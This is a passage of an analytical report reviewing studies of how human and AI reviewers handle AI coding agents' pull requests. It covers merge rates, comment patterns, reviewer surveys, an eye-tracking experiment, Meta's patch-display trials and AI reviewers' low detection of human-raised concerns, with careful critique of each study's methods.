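Much of the field research uses AIDev, a public collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests labeled as agent-written or human-written. Researchers often study a subset of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. For these projects, AIDev also includes review activity.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* compared the five agents in this subset. It measured structure by counting the headings and list items per 1,000 characters of each description. This favors short descriptions, since two headings in 400 characters score 5, while five headings in 2,000 characters score 2.5. It also counts a heading like "Summary" as much as one like "Known risks".

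| Agent | Share merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | about 1 minute |
| Cursor | 65% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 59% | 2 hours |
| Devin | 54% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 13 hours |

Codex used by far the most headings and lists, and its pull requests had the highest merge rate and the shortest time to completion. The researchers suggest that clear organization may help reviewers understand a change faster, but they acknowledge that the structured descriptions may have come with simpler changes or better code.

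Simpler changes could plausibly explain Codex's result, because Codex also changed less code and split its work into fewer steps. The analysis compared agents with one another, not structured and unstructured descriptions by the same agent, so it has only five data points on structure. Any other difference between Codex and the other agents could also explain the result. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and still came second on both measures.

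The one-minute median is also hard to attribute to easier reading. About half of the completed Codex pull requests were open for roughly a minute or less, which is hardly enough time to read a description and a diff. In many of these cases, the person who requested the change had probably either checked it before opening the pull request or not checked it at all. It's impossible to tell from the data which happened, although errors are much more likely to be missed if the change wasn't checked.

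The link with response time is weaker still. By the study's measure of effect size, differences between agents accounted for about a third of the variation in completion time but only about 2% of the variation in the time to a first comment. The 2% figure covers only the 7,408 pull requests that received a reviewer's comment.

### What a description asks for

In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) analyzed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, with data collected up to 2019, before coding agents existed. They used a language model to mark which of six elements each description included, such as the purpose of the change, an explanation of the code or how the author had tested it.

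Most elements of a description had little connection with how the review went. Descriptions that explained the testing were no more likely to lead to a merge than others (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no association). The clearest exception was the 16% of pull requests that asked for a particular kind of feedback, which had longer reviews, more comments and a higher merge rate. Their odds of being merged were 64% to 72% higher, which Pirouzkhah and colleagues describe as being 64% to 72% more likely to be merged. The probability rises by less than that. Raising the odds by 72% would take a pull request's chance of being merged from 70% to about 80%.

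A request such as "Please check whether the discount should come off before tax" leaves the reviewer to find the answer, as a blank checklist does, whereas an entry under "Assumptions" already gives one. This might be a reason to have agents ask questions in their reports. However, core members of a project were more likely to request specific feedback, and people who request it may be more involved in the review generally. The statistical models adjusted for several such differences but couldn't rule them all out. The extra comments also don't show that reviewers found more bugs, because they could equally be about naming or style.

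The same ambiguity affects research on templates, which give descriptions fixed fields. According to earlier work that Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite, projects with templates tend to have shorter reviews and fewer comments. The fields may supply information that reviewers would otherwise have to ask for, or reviewers may look less closely when they see a complete form. Either would reduce the number of comments, but only the second would let more errors through.

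Another cited study found that pull requests with longer descriptions tend to take longer to review. The length of the description may not be the cause, since a large change usually needs both a longer description and more time to check.

### How much people comment on agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests from the same projects. This controls for some differences between projects, but not for differences in the size or difficulty of the changes. The researchers first removed 1,044 pull requests that the AIDev dataset had labeled as human but that automated accounts or agents had created.

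| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with a comment from a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Comments from people | 6,354 | 4,412 |
| Share of those that were direct review or ordinary discussion | 65.5% | 93.6% |
| Share that gave instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Share that involved other automated tools | 8.5% | 4.8% |

People took part about equally often in agent-written and human-written pull requests, but they wrote fewer direct review comments on the agents' work. The study's figures work out to 0.43 such comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one.

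The direct review category is a poor measure of how much people evaluated the code. It includes "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), because Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate these from real criticism. It also leaves out evaluations phrased as instructions to an agent. "Copilot, fix the refund total" would count as an instruction, even though the reviewer must have found the refund bug before writing it. To a human author, the reviewer might have written "The refund total is wrong", which would count as direct review. The difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect how people talk to agents.

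The figures may also leave out many comments on specific lines of code. Duma and colleagues report 39,122 comments for the full subset of 33,596 pull requests. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* gives exactly the same number for general comments, which are one of AIDev's three tables of review activity. The other two contain 28,875 formal reviews and 26,868 review comments. If the comparison used only the general comments, it missed the line comments, where reviewers usually point out bugs. That could help explain why it found human participation in only 16% of the subset, while the description-style study found a reviewer's comment on 22%.

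In the full subset, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from AI. These figures don't show that people failed to check the work, because a maintainer who reads every line and merges the change without commenting leaves the same record as one who merges it unread.

### When reviewers want an explanation

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked how likely respondents were to accept various changes without asking for further explanation, assuming the automated checks had passed.

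| Type of change | "Likely" or "very likely" to accept if a person wrote it | The same if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79% | 62% |
| Refactoring that should not change behavior | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% |
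| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest gap was for refactoring, reorganizing code without changing what it does. Passing tests don't prove that a refactoring left behavior unchanged, because they cover only the behavior that somebody thought to test. For example, an agent could easily move the line that saves an order's total, and the discount tests would still pass. For the riskiest changes, most reviewers wanted an explanation no matter who had written the code.

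Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second, which may have encouraged contrasting answers. It also asked specifically about additional *human* explanation.

A description can also determine whether a review starts. To review AI-written work, 67% of respondents require passing tests and 57% require a clear description. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (65%), ahead of missing tests and very large changes (51% each). A well-written report may therefore get a reviewer's attention sooner. But agents can easily write clear descriptions, so a clear description no longer shows that a person understood the change.

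Many respondents said they had become more careful. Of the 200 who described a relevant change in how they review, 125 mentioned active checks, such as running the code or inspecting the tests. One had stopped skimming new tests because AI can generate many that appear to cover everything but miss important cases. That reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the skipped test for expired codes.

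The survey can't show whether people do what they described. Records of behavior can also be hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. The reviewers may have been stricter with the AI-written code, or it may have contained more mistakes.

### Whether an AI label changes how people review

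In the eye-tracking study described earlier, Khojah and colleagues kept the code the same and changed only what reviewers believed about its author. People looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but didn't scan it in more detail. The label added about 15 seconds of viewing time for one 25-line passage, but made almost no difference for very short passages.

Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged labeled and unlabeled code by the same criteria. The other twelve looked for different things. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code could therefore lead them to find different errors, depending on what they already think of AI.

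The label did not test the effect of authorship alone, however, because it also highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some moved back and forth between prompt and code to check that the AI had done what it was asked. Part of the extra viewing time may have come from this comparison rather than from suspicion of AI. A third version, with the label but no prompt, would help separate the two effects.

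Including the prompt in an agent's report helps because a person wrote it before the work began. A reviewer can use it to judge whether the agent did the right job, which the agent's own summary might obscure. But the prompt can have the same gaps as the report. For example, a request to accept discount codes and refuse expired ones doesn't mention refunds either.

The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether people found them. Different people saw the same passages with and without the label, so counting the faults found in each case would have shown whether the extra time was useful.

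Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which people looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a patch was automated. A reviewer who did this with the discount code change might be more likely to notice the skipped test but less likely to notice the moved line.

### Meta's trials of visible and collapsed patches

Two randomized trials at Meta provide the strongest field evidence that a display affects what reviewers check. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool that writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. For example, if a reviewer asks for a missing check, the tool writes a patch that adds it, which the code's author can apply or ignore.

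In the first trial (October and November 2024), reviewers saw the AI's patches below their own comments. In the second, which began in late November, the tool still showed the patches to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, who could open them. Each trial had a comparison group without AI patches.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
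|---|---|---|
| Time the code spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time until the review closed | +3.0% | +0.3% |

Only the first two increases with visible patches were statistically significant. The second is 5.5% in the study's text but 6.7% in its table of results.

The AI patches were meant to help authors, but reviewers told the company that they felt they had to read and vet every patch before accepting a change. Review times were longer when the tool displayed more patches, even if reviewers viewed them without accepting or rejecting any.

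The second trial is weaker evidence that collapsing the patches solved the problem. Its p-value implies that the time reviewers spent looking could have changed by anywhere from roughly −4% to +7%, so a slowdown as large as the first is still possible. The trials also ran at different times of year.

Maddila and colleagues treated slower reviews as a harm to avoid and did not measure errors. The extra minutes may have been worthwhile if reviewers caught faulty patches. Reviewers' checks apparently did not stop many patches from going in, since authors applied patches for about the same share of the comments that called for a code change in both trials (10.7% and 10.5%). But the study doesn't show how many of the applied patches were wrong, or whether reviewers spent less time on the author's own code while they checked the AI's.

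An agent's report might not have the same effect. A patch is new code that could end up in the product, whereas "All 14 discount tests pass" is a statement about code the reviewer already has to judge, so reviewers may feel less obliged to verify the statement. Collapsing a report would probably save reading time, but it would also hide assumptions a reviewer might want to question, such as the limit of one discount code per order.

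### What human reviewers raise and AI reviewers miss

If people check less of agents' work, a second AI could check more of it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied this in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, using instruction files, which tell agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. These files are useful for studying omissions because ordinary tests can't show that a rule is missing.

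The researchers collected 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, 69% of which also changed other files. In 33% of the pull requests, reviewers commented, but not on the instruction file. They may have overlooked the file, as people might overlook errors outside a report, or they may have read it and found nothing wrong.

Where reviewers did comment on the instruction file, people and AI concentrated on different problems.

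| Subject of the comment | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Incorrect facts | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Rules that should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

In one human comment about missing content, the reviewer asked the author to list what an agent would need before running a test. The reviewer had to know what the task involved to ask for this, and finding the refund bug requires similar knowledge.

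The number of comments was a poor measure of how much reviewers had checked. About 40% of AI comments summarized the changes without judging them, and 19% of human comments were approvals with no further comment. A project with an AI reviewer could therefore receive many review comments but little evaluation of its code.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers could find the problems that people had raised. They gave three AI review tools the full project as it stood at the original review. Each tool found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 human concerns that the researchers had checked and judged valid. Together, the tools found 6.9%.

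The tools found between 0.8% and 4.2% of the concerns about missing content, which is close to their overall results, so these figures don't show that they were especially bad at finding omissions. The scoring was strict, since a tool received no credit for a valid problem that the original reviewers had not mentioned. No second group of people reviewed the same files, so it isn't clear how many of these concerns another human reviewer would have raised.

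AI reviewers can also give false reassurance. One tool praised a file for using the correct folder structure, although a human reviewer had found that the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

### Data that would measure errors found

The instruction-file study measures how often pull request authors acted on concerns, which is more informative than a count of comments. Of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed and whose outcome was known, authors had acted on 71%. A change made in response to a comment suggests that the comment identified a real problem, although the author may just have wanted to end the discussion. The measure also leaves out problems that nobody raised.

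To estimate what reviewers miss, a project could have experts re-review a random sample of agents' pull requests, including those that maintainers merged without comment. The experts would record every error they found and whether the agent's description had mentioned that part of the work. Comparing these errors with the ones the original reviewers caught would give separate detection rates for work the description mentioned and work it omitted. Those rates would be somewhat too high, because the experts would also miss some errors.

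A company could measure the effect of the report itself by showing it to a random subset of reviewers, much as Meta did with patches. Suppose reviewers find 50% of errors without a report and 60% with one. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 385 faulty changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one change in five is faulty, each group would need about 1,900 changes in total, and more to compare errors inside and outside the report. A large company would have enough changes, since Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands a day, but having experts check nearly 4,000 of them would be expensive.

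Planting errors would reduce the cost, but someone would have to remove them all before release, and they might be easier to spot than the errors an agent makes itself.

Bug reports filed after a merge take even less effort to use. A project would need to trace each bug to the change that introduced it and record whether the pull request's description had mentioned the affected part. This is more precise than counting later fixes to the same file, as the large study of file order did, but it takes time and misses bugs that nobody notices.
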